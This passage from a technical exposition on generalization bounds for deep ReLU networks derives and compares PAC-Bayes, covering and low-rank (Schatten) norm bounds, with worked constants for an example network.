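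Let $\mathcal B_L$ be the functions of norm at most 1 at depth $L$. Nakhleh and Nowak prove that the Rademacher complexity of $\mathcal B_L$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt{(L+\ln d)/n}$, and that its metric entropy in root-mean-square distance is at most of order $(L+\ln d)/\varepsilon^2$. The proof adapts the method of peeling off layers inside an exponential and extends it to other activation functions. The known lower bound on the entropy, of order $\varepsilon^{-2d/(d+3)}$, comes from two-layer networks and does not grow with depth. The exponents of $1/\varepsilon$ in the upper and lower bounds are close when the input dimension $d$ is large.

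For inputs with a single coordinate between $-1$ and 1, the dependence on depth disappears completely:

$$\mathcal B_2\subset\mathcal B_L\subset2\,\mathcal B_2\qquad\text{for every }L\ge2.$$

Every function in the deep class is a function in the two-layer class multiplied by a factor of at most 2. Nakhleh and Nowak prove this using the sum of the total change in a function's slope and two terms for its values and slopes at the endpoints. Neither the ReLU function nor the weighted averaging in a layer with bounded weights increases this sum. The sum is at most 2 for the straight lines at the first layer, so it stays at most 2 at every depth.

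A standard argument for depth is that a small network of depth $L$ can compute a sawtooth function with $2^L-1$ kinks, while a two-layer network needs a unit for each kink. But the deep network saves units by amplifying at every layer. The slopes of the sawtooth are also about $2^L$, and its norm at any depth is at least $(2^L-1)2^L$, which is about a million at $L=10$.

With more input coordinates, the total change in slope is still at most 2 along any line through the centre of the unit ball. But depth does add functions in this case, since a pyramid-shaped function can have a finite norm at three layers and an infinite one at two. Nobody knows how many other functions of this kind there are, so it is unclear whether the explicit $\sqrt L$ is necessary for inputs with several coordinates.

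### Measured norms in place of worst cases

The output norm reaches $B\prod_ls_l$ only if some input is aligned with the most strongly amplified direction at every layer, so this bound can be far too large. A matrix with $h=1{,}000$ and stable rank 10 stretches a vector in a random direction by only about $\|W\|_F/\sqrt h$, a tenth of its spectral norm. If this held at all five layers, the true output would be smaller than the worst case by a factor of about 100,000. Trained networks do amplify some directions of the data, so the real factor is somewhere between 1 and 100,000, and we can measure it on the training set.

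A measurement on the training set doesn't guarantee anything about new inputs, though. Loss function augmentation solves this by including the measured quantities in the loss. Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues explain it for two layers in *Norm-Based Generalisation Bounds for Deep Multi-Class Convolutional Neural Networks*. Let $b$ be the length of the longest hidden-layer output on the training examples. The augmented loss is the maximum of the usual margin loss and a second loss, which rises to 1 when the hidden output is longer than a fixed multiple of $b$. Because the augmented loss is never smaller than either of these losses, bounding it on new data bounds both the test error and the probability that a new input's hidden output is longer than that multiple. On all other inputs, the proof can use $b$ instead of the spectral norm of the first layer.

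For a deep fully connected network, let $A_l$ be the largest length of the output of layer $l$ on the training examples, with $A_L=\gamma$. Let $\rho_{l\to m}$ be the largest factor by which layers $l+1$ to $m$ can amplify a change. The main term of the bound is then $\big(\sum_lT_l^{2/3}\big)^{3/2}/\sqrt n$, with

$$T_l=A_{l-1}\,\|W_l^\top-M_l^\top\|_{2,1}\,\max_{m>l}\frac{\rho_{l\to m}}{A_m}\quad(l<L),\qquad T_L=\frac{A_{L-1}}{\gamma}\,\|W_L-M_L\|_F .$$

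If we replace $A_{l-1}$ and $\rho_{l\to L}$ by their worst-case values, the term for $m=L$ becomes $\kappa\,b_l/s_l$, as in the spectral bound. The measured version is smaller when the activations reaching layer $l$ have small norm. The bound takes a maximum over $m$ because the augmented loss has to control every later layer as well as the final margin, so a later layer whose output has very small norm can make the bound larger.

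For the last layer, the bound can use the Frobenius norm instead of the (2,1) norm, because the margin depends on the largest change in any one score and errors do not add up across scores. If the rows of that layer have equal length, its (2,1) norm is proportional to the number of classes, and its Frobenius norm is proportional to the square root of that number.

The factors $\rho_{l\to m}$ are still worst cases over all inputs. A ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off, so its amplification near a given example is exactly the spectral norm of the Jacobian, the product of the weight matrices after we set the rows of inactive units to zero. But replacing the weights by a nearby centre may switch some units and so change the Jacobian. Ledent and colleagues describe two ways around this. The bound of Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) has a factor of one over the smallest absolute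 preactivation (the input to a unit) across all units and training examples. The example network has 4,000 hidden units and 60,000 examples, so this is the smallest of 240 million numbers. If they were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the smallest would be about four billionths of that maximum, and the factor would be very large. Wei and Ma (2019) avoid this factor by assuming that the slope of the activation function changes smoothly, which excludes ReLU.

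## Deriving the norm bound with PAC-Bayes

The covering proof replaces a trained network by a nearby member of a finite list. PAC-Bayes replaces it by a random neighbour, which leads to nearly the same norm bound with a shorter proof. Write $r_l=\|W_l\|_F^2/\|W_l\|_2^2$ for the stable rank of layer $l$, and $\kappa=B\prod_l\|W_l\|_2/\gamma$ as before. In their 2017 PAC-Bayes paper, Neyshabur and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every ReLU network satisfies

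$$R(w)\le\hat R_\gamma(w)+C\sqrt{\frac{\kappa^2L^2\,h\ln(hL)\sum_lr_l+\ln(nL/\delta)}{n}}$$

for some constant $C$. The proof has two lemmas, one about removing the randomness from a PAC-Bayes bound and one about how noise travels through the layers.

### From a noisy network to the trained one

The PAC-Bayes theorem covers a predictor that draws fresh weights for every prediction, but people use the trained network itself. Margins connect the two. Add random noise $u$ to the trained weights $w$, and suppose that with probability at least $1/2$ the noise is harmless, meaning that it changes every score by less than $\gamma/4$ on every input of length at most $B$. Then, for any prior $P$ fixed before seeing the data,

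$$R(w)\le\hat R_\gamma(w)+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln(6n/\delta)}{n-1}} .$$

The noise appears only in the divergence, and the guarantee is for the single network $w$. The argument, which Langford, Shawe-Taylor and McAllester had used for linear classifiers, has four steps.

1. **Keep only harmless noise.** Let $Q$ be the distribution of $w+u$, let $Z\ge1/2$ be the probability of harmless noise, and let $\tilde Q$ be $Q$ restricted to harmless draws.
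2. **Compare the margins.** Harmless noise moves every margin by less than $\gamma/2$, so every network in $\tilde Q$ can stand in for $w$ just as the nearest centre did in the counting bound.
3. **Apply the PAC-Bayes theorem to $\tilde Q$**, counting an example as an error if its margin is at most $\gamma/2$. Step 2 turns the left-hand side into the test error of $w$ and the training term into $\hat R_\gamma(w)$.
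4. **Account for the discarded noise.** The divergence of $Q$ splits into a harmless part and a harmful part:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=Z\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde Q\|P)+(1-Z)\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde Q^c\|P)-H(Z).$$

$\tilde Q^c$ is $Q$ restricted to harmful draws, and $H(Z)$ is the entropy of a coin flip with probability $Z$ of heads, which is below 1. Divergences are never negative, so $\mathrm{KL}(\tilde Q\|P)\le(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+1)/Z$, which is at most $2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+2$ because $Z\ge 1/2$.

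The constant 4 comes from this doubling and from the loose version of the PAC-Bayes theorem that Neyshabur and colleagues start with. With McAllester's form of the theorem, the constant would be 1.

### How far the noise travels

We now need to know how much noise is harmless. Let $U_l$ be the noise in layer $l$ and write $s_l=\|W_l\|_2$. The second lemma states that if $\|U_l\|_2\le s_l/L$ in every layer, then on every input of length at most $B$

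$$\|f_{w+u}(x)-f_w(x)\|\le e\,B\prod_ls_l\,\sum_l\frac{\|U_l\|_2}{s_l}.$$

The proof is by induction over the layers. Let $a$ be the input to layer $l$ in the original network, $a'$ the input to the same layer in the noisy one, and $\Delta_l$ the distance between the two outputs of the layer. We can split the change in the output into two parts:

$$(W_l+U_l)a'-W_la=(W_l+U_l)(a'-a)+U_la .$$

The ReLU function never increases a difference, so $\|a'-a\|\le\Delta_{l-1}$. The vector $a$ has length at most $B\prod_{i<l}s_i$. Therefore

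$$\Delta_l\le\Big(1+\frac1L\Big)s_l\,\Delta_{l-1}+\|U_l\|_2\,B\prod_{i<l}s_i .$$

The induction hypothesis is

$$\Delta_l\le\Big(1+\frac1L\Big)^{l}B\prod_{i\le l}s_i\,\sum_{i\le l}\frac{\|U_i\|_2}{s_i}.$$

Both sides are zero at $l=0$. If the induction hypothesis holds for layer $l-1$, the first part of the recursion gives every term of the new sum except the last, which comes from the second part. At the output we use $(1+1/L)^L\le e$.

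The factor $e$ arises because a noisy matrix can stretch a vector up to $1+1/L$ times as much as $W_l$ can. Over $L$ layers these factors multiply to at most $(1+1/L)^L$, which is below $e$ at any depth and about 2.5 for five layers. If the noise in each layer could be as large as the layer itself, the factor would be $2^L$. The covering proof had no factor like $e$ because its centres obeyed the same norm limits as the network.

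### Choosing the noise

The proof uses the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every weight, which suits a network only if its layers have similar norms. We can make the norms equal because multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by a positive constant and dividing another by it doesn't change the scores. We therefore rescale every layer to the spectral norm $\beta=(\prod_ls_l)^{1/L}$, which also leaves the margins, $\kappa$ and the stable ranks unchanged.

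Rebalancing can make the bound much smaller. If two layers have equal stable rank but spectral norms of 10 and 0.1, the layer with norm 0.1 limits the noise and the layer with norm 10 dominates $\|w\|^2$. The divergence is then 1,275 times what it would be if both norms were rebalanced to 1, and the bound is 36 times as large.

Next we need the spectral norm of the noise. A Gaussian matrix with $h^2$ independent entries has a Frobenius norm of about $h\sigma$, but it spreads this over all directions and stretches no vector by nearly that much. Neyshabur and colleagues use a tail bound due to Tropp:

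$$\Pr\big[\|U_l\|_2>t\big]\le2h\,e^{-t^2/(2h\sigma^2)} .$$

A union bound over the layers shows that, with probability at least $1/2$, every layer has $\|U_l\|_2\le\sigma\sqrt{2h\ln(4hL)}$. In the example network this bound is $141\sigma$, while the Frobenius norm of $U_l$ is about $1{,}000\sigma$.

If we put this into the second lemma and require the result to be at most $\gamma/4$, we get the largest $\sigma$ that the proof allows. But $\sigma$ is also the standard deviation of the prior, and so it cannot depend on the trained weights through $\beta$. The proof therefore uses a value $\tilde\beta$ from a grid fixed in advance, with $|\beta-\tilde\beta|\le\beta/L$. The powers $\beta^{L-1}$ and $\tilde\beta^{L-1}$ then differ by at most a factor of $e$, and

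$$\sigma=\frac{\gamma}{42\,LB\,\tilde\beta^{L-1}\sqrt{h\ln(4hL)}} .$$

The constant 42 is $4\sqrt2\,e^2$ rounded up. This choice also satisfies the second lemma's condition, because $\|U_l\|_2$ is at most $\beta/(4eL\kappa)$ and $\kappa$ is at least $1/2$ for any network with a margin loss below 1.

The grid only needs to cover values of $\beta$ for which $1/2\le\kappa\le\sqrt n/2$, because the theorem holds trivially for smaller $\kappa$ and the bound exceeds 1 for larger $\kappa$. About $L\,n^{1/(2L)}$ grid points cover this range. The example network needs 15, and a union bound over 15 values adds 2.7 nats.

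The prior and posterior have the same variance, so the divergence is $\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. After rebalancing, $\|w\|^2=\beta^2\sum_lr_l$, and with $\tilde\beta=\beta$

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{42^2}{2}\,\kappa^2L^2\,h\ln(4hL)\sum_lr_l .$$

The first lemma then gives the theorem. Each factor in the bound on the gap comes from one step.

| Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| $\kappa$ | Second lemma: the other layers amplify the noise as much as possible, and the scores may move by only $\gamma/4$ |
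| $L$ | The noise of $L$ layers adds up, so each layer may have only $1/L$ of the allowed change |
| $\sqrt h$ | Spectral norm of a Gaussian matrix |
| $\sqrt{\ln(hL)}$ | Tail bound on that norm, for all layers at once |
| $\sqrt{\sum_lr_l}$ | Length of the weight vector in the divergence |

With equal stable ranks the last factor is $\sqrt{Lr}$, so depth enters as $L^{3/2}$ besides its effect on $\kappa$.

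### The example network, with constants

For the example network, $\kappa^2=100$, $L^2=25$, $\ln(4hL)\approx9.9$ and the stable ranks add up to 50. The divergence is

$$882\times100\times25\times1{,}000\times9.9\times50\approx1.1\times10^{12}\text{ nats},$$

and the bound on the gap is $4\sqrt{1.1\times10^{12}/60{,}000}\approx17{,}000$. It would drop below 1 only with more than 17 trillion training examples.

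Without constants and logarithms, the formula gives $\kappa L\sqrt{h\sum_lr_l/n}\approx46$. This number is useful for comparing how bounds scale, but it is not a valid bound. The factor of 374 between 46 and 17,000 is the product of 4 from the first lemma, $\sqrt{9.9}\approx3.1$ from the logarithm, and $42/\sqrt2\approx30$ from the limit of $\gamma/4$ on the scores and the two factors of $e$.

Better constants lower the bound only to about 730. Together, McAllester's form removes the 4, a finer grid removes nearly all of one factor of $e$, and a sharper estimate of the Gaussian spectral norm, about $2\sigma\sqrt h$, replaces $141\sigma$ with $65\sigma$.

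The larger loss comes from the norm form of the divergence. The allowed noise has $\sigma\approx4.8\times10^{-6}\,\beta$, while a typical weight is $0.0032\,\beta$, about 660 times larger. As the earlier comparison of the two Gaussian formulas showed, the norm form is accurate only if the noise is longer than the weight vector. With the same noise and the best prior variance, the divergence is

$$\frac p2\ln\Big(1+\frac{\|w\|^2}{p\sigma^2}\Big)=2{,}500{,}000\times\ln(436{,}800)\approx3.2\times10^7,$$

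and the bound is 93. Each weight contributes 6.5 nats, compared with 218,000 nats in the norm form.

We can tighten the bound further by requiring the noise to be harmless with probability 0.99 instead of 0.5. This raises the logarithm from 9.9 to 13.8, which adds less than 0.2 nats per weight, but discarding the harmful noise now raises the divergence by 1% instead of doubling it. With McAllester's constants, the bound is then about 17.

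| Calculation | Divergence (nats) | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling only, no constants or logarithms | – | 46 |
| Theorem with its constants | $1.1\times10^{12}$ | 17,000 |
| Same noise, best prior variance | $3.2\times10^{7}$ | 93 |
| The same, with 99% harmless noise and McAllester's constants | $3.3\times10^{7}$ | 17 |

The last figure is close to the 15.8 we got from counting weights at 6.0 nats each, because both calculations use the same worst-case amplification to set the precision of each weight. At this precision the divergence is in effect a weight count, and writing it in terms of norms only makes it larger. For fixed $\kappa$, $L$ and stable rank, the norm and dimension forms would roughly agree only at a width of about a billion.

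### Comparison with the covering bound and the VC bound

The covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues has the same factor $\kappa$, so the comparison is between

$$L\Big(\sum_l\frac{h\,\|W_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|_2^2}\Big)^{1/2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Big(\sum_l\Big(\frac{\|W_l^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|W_l\|_2}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

Bartlett and colleagues derive the first expression from the second with two inequalities. The first, from the previous section, is that the (2,1) norm is at most $\sqrt h$ times the Frobenius norm. The second is that $(\sum_i a_i^{2/3})^{3/2} \le L(\sum_i a_i^2)^{1/2}$ for any $L$ nonnegative numbers $a_i$, with equality when they are all the same. The PAC-Bayes expression is therefore never smaller than the covering expression. In the example network both inequalities hold with equality, so both expressions give 46. With only ten active units in each layer, the covering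 expression falls to 4.6, as before, but the PAC-Bayes expression stays at 46.

An early version of the covering bound was much worse than the PAC-Bayes bound because it used the sum of the absolute values of all the weights in place of the (2,1) norm. With dense, equal weights, this makes it 32 times larger, about 1,400 for the example network. Bartlett and colleagues then switched to the (2,1) norm, which ended the PAC-Bayes bound's advantage. But this comparison ignores constants. With the published constants, the covering bound is 275,000 for the example network, 16 times the PAC-Bayes bound.

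*Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (2019) objects that the benefit of derandomized PAC-Bayes bounds is unclear because Rademacher complexity gives finer bounds for single predictors. The comparison above supports this objection for the isotropic noise in this proof. The advantage of the PAC-Bayes proof is that we can change the noise, the prior and the perturbation lemma separately, and most later improvements come from such changes.

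Neyshabur and colleagues also ask when their bound can beat the VC bound, which is of order $\sqrt{L^2h^2/n}$. In the best case, with $\kappa$ about 1 and equal layers, the condition is

$$\|W_l\|_F<\sqrt{h/L}\;\|W_l\|_2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad r_l<h/L .$$

If $\kappa$ were 1, the PAC-Bayes bound would be smaller than the VC bound for the example network as long as the stable rank was below 200. A matrix of independent random weights has a stable rank of about $h/4=250$, which is too high, but moderately concentrated singular values are enough, and the example's stable rank of 10 is well below the limit. The actual $\kappa$ is 10, however, and the condition $\kappa^2Lr_l<h$ then requires a width above 5,000. At the example's width of 1,000, the VC bound is smaller (20 against 46, ignoring constants).

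### Measuring the noise on the data

The second lemma uses worst-case amplification. As with the activation norms in the previous section, measured values can replace the worst case only if the proof shows that they also hold for new inputs. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) show how to prove this in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience*.

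Nagarajan and Kolter first weaken the requirement for noise to count as harmless. Neyshabur and colleagues count a draw as harmful if it changes the scores too much on any input, including inputs that happen to line up with the noise. Nagarajan and Kolter instead fix the input and ask how often random noise is harmful there. They call a network noise-resilient at an input if at most a fraction $1/\sqrt n$ of the draws are harmful, which is 0.4% for $n=60{,}000$. For a fixed input $a$, the vector $U_la$ has independent Gaussian entries of standard deviation $\sigma\|a\|$, so it points in a random direction and only occasionally lines up with the directions that later layers amplify most. Using $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/2$ adds only a logarithm.

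The bound for a single network then has two extra terms, the fraction of training examples and the fraction of new inputs at which the network is not noise-resilient. We can measure the first but not the second. Nagarajan and Kolter bound the second by carrying conditions over from training data to new data one at a time. For a ReLU network the conditions are that on every training example

- the output of each hidden layer is not too long;
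- no preactivation is too close to zero;
- the Jacobian from each layer to each later layer has small rows and a small spectral norm.

The order of the conditions makes the argument work. If the lower layers satisfy their conditions at an input, small noise hardly changes the quantities in the next layer. We can then apply the PAC-Bayes argument to those quantities, treating each one's distance from its limit as a margin, and conclude that the next condition also holds on most new inputs. Each step costs one PAC-Bayes bound, and the number of steps grows with $L$. The result is, up to logarithms,

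$$R(w)\le\hat R_\gamma(w)+O\!\left(\frac{L\,\|w-w_0\|}{\sigma_*\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $w_0$ is the random initialization and $\sigma_*$ is the largest noise that the measured quantities allow. Centring the prior at $w_0$ instead of zero saves a factor of about $\sqrt h$, because an initial random matrix has a large Frobenius norm and training moves it by an amount that hardly grows with the width.

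The bound replaces the product of spectral norms with other terms, which Nagarajan and Kolter measured on MNIST networks of width 40. Apart from the one for preactivations, these terms were typically between 1 and 100 and grew with depth as $1.57^L$. The equivalent term with spectral norms reached $10^3$ to $10^5$ and grew as $2.15^L$. Both are exponential in depth, but the ratio of the spectral-norm term to the replacement terms grows by 37% with each extra layer.

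The obstacle is the factor from the previous section, one over the smallest preactivation, which enters through $1/\sigma_*$ because the noise must not switch any unit on or off. At moderate depths this factor makes the bound orders of magnitude larger than the spectral bounds, and the bound becomes smaller than them only at 28 layers. When Nagarajan and Kolter ignored the half of the units with the smallest preactivations, the factor dropped to about 100, but the result is not a valid bound. They regard the large factor as a flaw in the conditions they chose, not in the method, since earlier analyses of noise-resilience let a few units switch. The same framework would work with better conditions, provided they carry over from training data to new data in the same way.

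Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), classifies these data-dependent bounds as uniform convergence bounds, so even with better conditions, the limits of uniform convergence described in the background section also apply to them.

### Convolutional layers

The factor $\sqrt h$ comes from the spectral norm of a dense noise matrix. In a convolutional layer the noise affects only the filters, and Pitas, Vandergheynst and Davies (2018), in *PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds for Convolutional Neural Networks*, show that the spectral norm is then far smaller. For filters of size $q$ by $q$ with $a$ input and $b$ output channels, it is about

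$$\sigma q\,(\sqrt a+\sqrt b),$$

up to logarithms, whatever the size of the image. Take 3 by 3 filters with 64 input and output channels on a 32 by 32 image. The layer has 65,536 units, so a dense noise matrix would have a norm of about $514\sigma$. With the logarithmic terms included, the convolutional formula gives $61\sigma$, and the proof can use about eight times as much noise. Pitas and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the formula grows with the number of channels in the right way.

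This improvement comes from each unit having few connections, not from weight sharing. A layer with the same connections but separate weights at every position has a noise matrix of about the same norm. The same argument covers pruned dense layers. If every row and column has at most $s$ nonzero weights, $\sqrt s$ replaces $\sqrt h$.

The factor $\kappa$ remains in the bound. If every spectral norm were about 1, the convolutional bound for LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network, would be of order $\sqrt{10^4/n}$, or about 0.4 before constants for MNIST's 60,000 examples. Pitas and colleagues call that assumption quite strong and acknowledge that, on trained networks, their bound is still worse than one based on counting parameters.

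### Noise shaped to the network

So far the noise has had the same size in every weight. But some weights can change a lot without affecting the output, and more noise in those directions lowers the divergence. Banerjee, Chen and Zhou (2020), in *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds*, choose the variance of each weight's noise from the curvature of the training loss. Let $H_{jj}$ be the second derivative of the loss with respect to weight $j$, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the prior. Leaving out constants, their bound for a smooth predictor is

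$$R(w)\le\hat R_\gamma(w)+\frac1{2n}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^p\ln\max\{1,\sigma^2H_{jj}\}+\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{\sigma^2}\Big]+c_0\,e^{-\min(c_2\gamma^2,\,c_1\gamma)} .$$

A weight contributes to the sum only if its curvature exceeds $1/\sigma^2$, and at 100 times that threshold it adds $\ln100\approx4.6$. Only a few weights exceeded the threshold in Banerjee and colleagues' experiments. A smaller $\sigma$ raises the threshold but increases the distance term. The bound is therefore small if the weights that moved far from their initial values during training have low curvature, even if the others have high curvature.

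Banerjee and colleagues use the fact that, on any one input, a ReLU network is a linear function of that input through only the active connections. They track the random changes in the active connections from layer to layer, which avoids the product of spectral norms but requires a larger margin that depends on $\|w\|$. In their experiments, the bound fell as the training set grew and rose with the share of random labels.

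The last term bounds the probability that noise changes the margin substantially. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) point out in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* that this term does not shrink with $n$, so at a fixed margin, more data cannot lower the bound below it.

Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, derive the shape of the noise from the layers instead. They look for a sensitivity matrix $A$ with

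$$\max_k\big|f_{w+u}(x)_k-f_w(x)_k\big|\le\|Au\|\qquad\text{for every input }x,$$

where $k$ runs over the scores, and let the noise have covariance $\sigma^2S$. Its average effect $\mathbb E\|Au\|^2$ is $\sigma^2$ times the trace of $ASA^\top$, and with probability at least $1/2$ the actual value is at most $c=4.05$ times the average. This fixes $\sigma$. Minimizing an upper bound on the divergence then gives

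$$S=\Big(I+\frac{16c\,\|w\|^2}{\gamma^2}A^\top A\Big)^{-1},$$

which puts little noise in the directions to which the output is sensitive and leaves the others near the prior variance.

The result depends on $A$. The safe choice, which follows from the second lemma, is a multiple of the identity in each layer. That lemma uses the Frobenius norm of the noise, $h\sigma$, instead of its spectral norm, so $h^2$ replaces $h\ln(hL)$ in the theorem, and the bound for the example network becomes about ten times larger. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that this version is looser for wide networks.

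Their low-rank choice is much more favourable. A network with $K$ classes has only $K$ scores, so at a given input small changes to a layer affect the scores in at most $K$ directions. Noise in all other directions does not affect them, and $K$ replaces $h\ln(hL)$. With ten classes, the example network's scaling figure would fall from 46 to 4.6. The factors $\kappa$, $L$ and the stable ranks remain.

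The proof of this improvement has gaps. It replaces the change in the scores with its first-order approximation and drops the remainder, although the derandomization lemma needs a bound on the actual change. It also takes the $K$ directions from the Jacobian at a particular input, while the lemma needs one noise distribution that is harmless on all inputs. Different inputs can have different sensitive directions, and together these may fill most of the space. The version for convolutions with wrap-around also has a gap, because it treats the ReLU as if it commuted with the Fourier transform. The low-rank formula is therefore better read as an estimate of what noise shaping could achieve than as an established bound.

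### Derandomizing without margins

All the bounds above use a margin to extend a guarantee for the noisy network to the trained one. An alternative is to prove a guarantee not for the trained network but for a single network drawn at random from the posterior. Lemire Paquin and colleagues describe such results, called disintegrated bounds, which need no margin but can fail because of an unlucky draw as well as an unlucky training set.

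Lemire Paquin and colleagues keep the trained network and use smoothness. Let $\ell(w)$ be the average loss on new data, $\hat\ell(w)$ the average loss on the training set, and $Q$ Gaussian noise around the trained weights $w$. Then

$$\ell(w)-\hat\ell(w)=\mathbb E_Q\big[\ell-\hat\ell\,\big]+\Big(\big[\ell(w)-\mathbb E_Q\,\ell\big]-\big[\hat\ell(w)-\mathbb E_Q\,\hat\ell\,\big]\Big).$$

This is an identity, and the PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the first term on the right. The remaining term is the gap between new data and training data in how much the loss at the centre differs from the average loss around it. For a smooth loss and a smooth network, the loss at the centre differs from the average by order $\sigma^2$. Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound the remaining term by quantities that shrink as $1/\sqrt n$ and depend on the first and second derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights.

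Every leftover term vanishes as $n$ grows, and the bound can use the same loss that training minimizes. But the argument requires smoothness, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks or the error rate. The bound also still includes the full divergence between prior and posterior.

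## Using low rank in the weight matrices

An $h\times h$ matrix of rank $k$ is the product of an $h\times k$ matrix and a $k\times h$ matrix, so $2hk$ numbers describe it. At width 1,000 and rank 10, that is 20,000 instead of a million. Counting bounds do not use this reduction, and the spectral bound reflects it only partly, through the stable rank.

### Why trained matrices are often close to low rank

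Weight decay adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training loss. Its effect is easiest to see in a deep linear network, which has no ReLU functions and computes $x\mapsto Ax$ with $A=W_L\cdots W_1$. Many choices of layers give the same $A$, and weight decay favours the one with the smallest sum of squares. In their 2025 paper on rank-sparse networks, Ledent and colleagues start from a theorem of Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021) that gives this smallest sum:

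$$\min_{W_L\cdots W_1=A}\ \sum_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|_F^2 \;=\; L\sum_i\sigma_i(A)^{2/L},$$

where $\sigma_i(A)$ are the singular values of $A$ and the hidden layers are at least as wide as its smaller dimension. The minimum splits each singular value evenly, so every layer has the singular values $\sigma_i^{1/L}$.

The matrix from the background section, with singular values 4 and 3, has Frobenius norm 5. When a linear network with two layers represents this matrix, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is 14, compared with 10 for a rank-one matrix of the same norm. With ten layers, the sums are 25.7 and 13.8. As depth grows, their ratio approaches 2, the ratio of the ranks, so weight decay in a very deep linear network is almost a penalty on rank.

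The theory is more limited for ReLU networks. Under specific conditions, the outputs of the layers converge to a common rank, the bottleneck rank, which is roughly the smallest dimension that can represent the data. This result concerns the features, not the weights. If the inputs to a layer span only $k$ dimensions, some matrix of rank $k$ gives the same outputs on the training set, but the trained matrix may still have full rank. Ledent and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, since their bounds need low-rank weights, and add that smaller networks do not always have them.

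### Schatten quantities as a soft rank

The sum on the right of the theorem is a Schatten quantity. For an index $q$ between 0 and 2, it is $\sum_i\sigma_i(W)^q$, and its $q$-th root is the Schatten norm (a quasi-norm for $q<1$, because the triangle inequality fails). The literature calls the index $p$, which here stands for the number of weights. Dividing by the spectral norm gives a soft rank:

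$$S_q(W)=\sum_i\Big(\frac{\sigma_i(W)}{\sigma_1(W)}\Big)^q .$$

For a weight matrix with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, the sum $\sum_i (\sigma_i/\sigma_1)^q$ is the stable rank at $q=2$ and approaches the ordinary rank as $q$ goes to zero. If the singular values are 4 and 0.1, the sum is 1.0006 at $q=2$, 1.025 at $q=1$, 1.16 at $q=0.5$ and 2 at $q=0$.

### Counting matrices of exact rank

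To cover the matrices with rank at most $k$ and spectral norm at most $s$, we can write $W=UV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ have $k$ columns and spectral norm at most $\sqrt s$, as Sakai and Imaizumi do in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026). Moving $U$ and $V$ changes $W$ by at most $\sqrt s$ times the sum of the two changes. It is therefore enough to cover each factor to precision $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt s)$, and the volume argument gives

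$$\ln N(\varepsilon)\le 2hk\,\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{4s}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

Using this cover in the counting proof for deep networks replaces $p\ln(1+8L\kappa)$ with $2hkL\ln(1+16L\kappa)$. If every matrix in the example network had exact rank 10, the total would be 670,000 nats instead of 30 million, and the bound on the gap would fall from 15.8 to 2.4. Choosing the ranks after training adds a union bound of about 35 nats. With the same number of examples, the bound would drop below 1 only at rank 1, where it is 0.75. At rank 10, it would drop below 1 only with more than 334,000 examples.

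### The interpolation cover

Trained matrices seldom have singular values of exactly zero, but they often have many small ones. Ledent and colleagues handle these by splitting the matrix at a singular-value threshold $\tau$. Suppose $\|W\|_2\le s$, $S=S_q(W)$, the inputs have length at most $B$, and the cover must approximate every output on every training example to within $\varepsilon$. We omit constants and logarithms.

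1. **Count the large part.** Each singular value above $\tau$ contributes more than $\tau^q$ to the Schatten quantity $Ss^q$, so there are at most $Ss^q/\tau^q$ of them. Covering this low-rank part takes about $hSs^q/\tau^q$ nats.
2. **Bound the tail by its norm.** At most $h$ singular values remain, each no larger than $\tau$, so the squared Frobenius norm of the tail is at most $h\tau^2$. A norm-based cover of linear functions takes about $h\tau^2B^2/\varepsilon^2$ nats.
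3. **Balance the two.** Raising $\tau$ shrinks the first entropy and increases the second. They are equal at $\tau^{q+2}=Ss^q\varepsilon^2/B^2$.

Substituting this threshold gives

$$\ln N(\varepsilon)\;\lesssim\; h\,S_q(W)^{\frac{2}{q+2}}\Big(\frac{sB}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{\frac{2q}{q+2}} .$$

At $q=0$, the entropy depends on the precision $\varepsilon$ only through the omitted logarithm, as in a bound that counts weights. At $q=2$, it grows as $1/\varepsilon$, still more slowly than the $1/\varepsilon^2$ of a purely norm-based cover.

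### The bound for a fully connected network

Two things change when we combine the layers. In a hidden layer, the error that matters is the length of the whole output vector, which can be $\sqrt h$ times the error in one output, so the cover must be finer by that factor. As in the counting proof, each layer may also contribute only $1/L$ of the total error. For equal layers and one common index, the main term of the bound is

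$$\frac{L}{\sqrt n}\,(L\kappa)^{\frac{q}{q+2}}\,S_q^{\frac1{q+2}}\,h^{\frac{q+1}{q+2}} .$$

The full theorem allows a different index in each layer and holds for all indices at once, so we can choose them after training. Allowing this choice adds a term of order $\sqrt{L^3/n}$, about 0.05 for the example network. One factor of $\sqrt L$ in the main term comes from the logarithm of the product of spectral norms, which Ledent and colleagues treat as proportional to $L$.

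This bound also grows more slowly with that product, because $\kappa$ has exponent $q/(q+2)$, which is at most $1/2$, instead of 1. Doubling all five spectral norms multiplies the spectral bound by 32. It multiplies this bound by 5.7 at $q=2$ and by 3.2 at $q=1$, and changes it only by a logarithmic factor at $q=0$.

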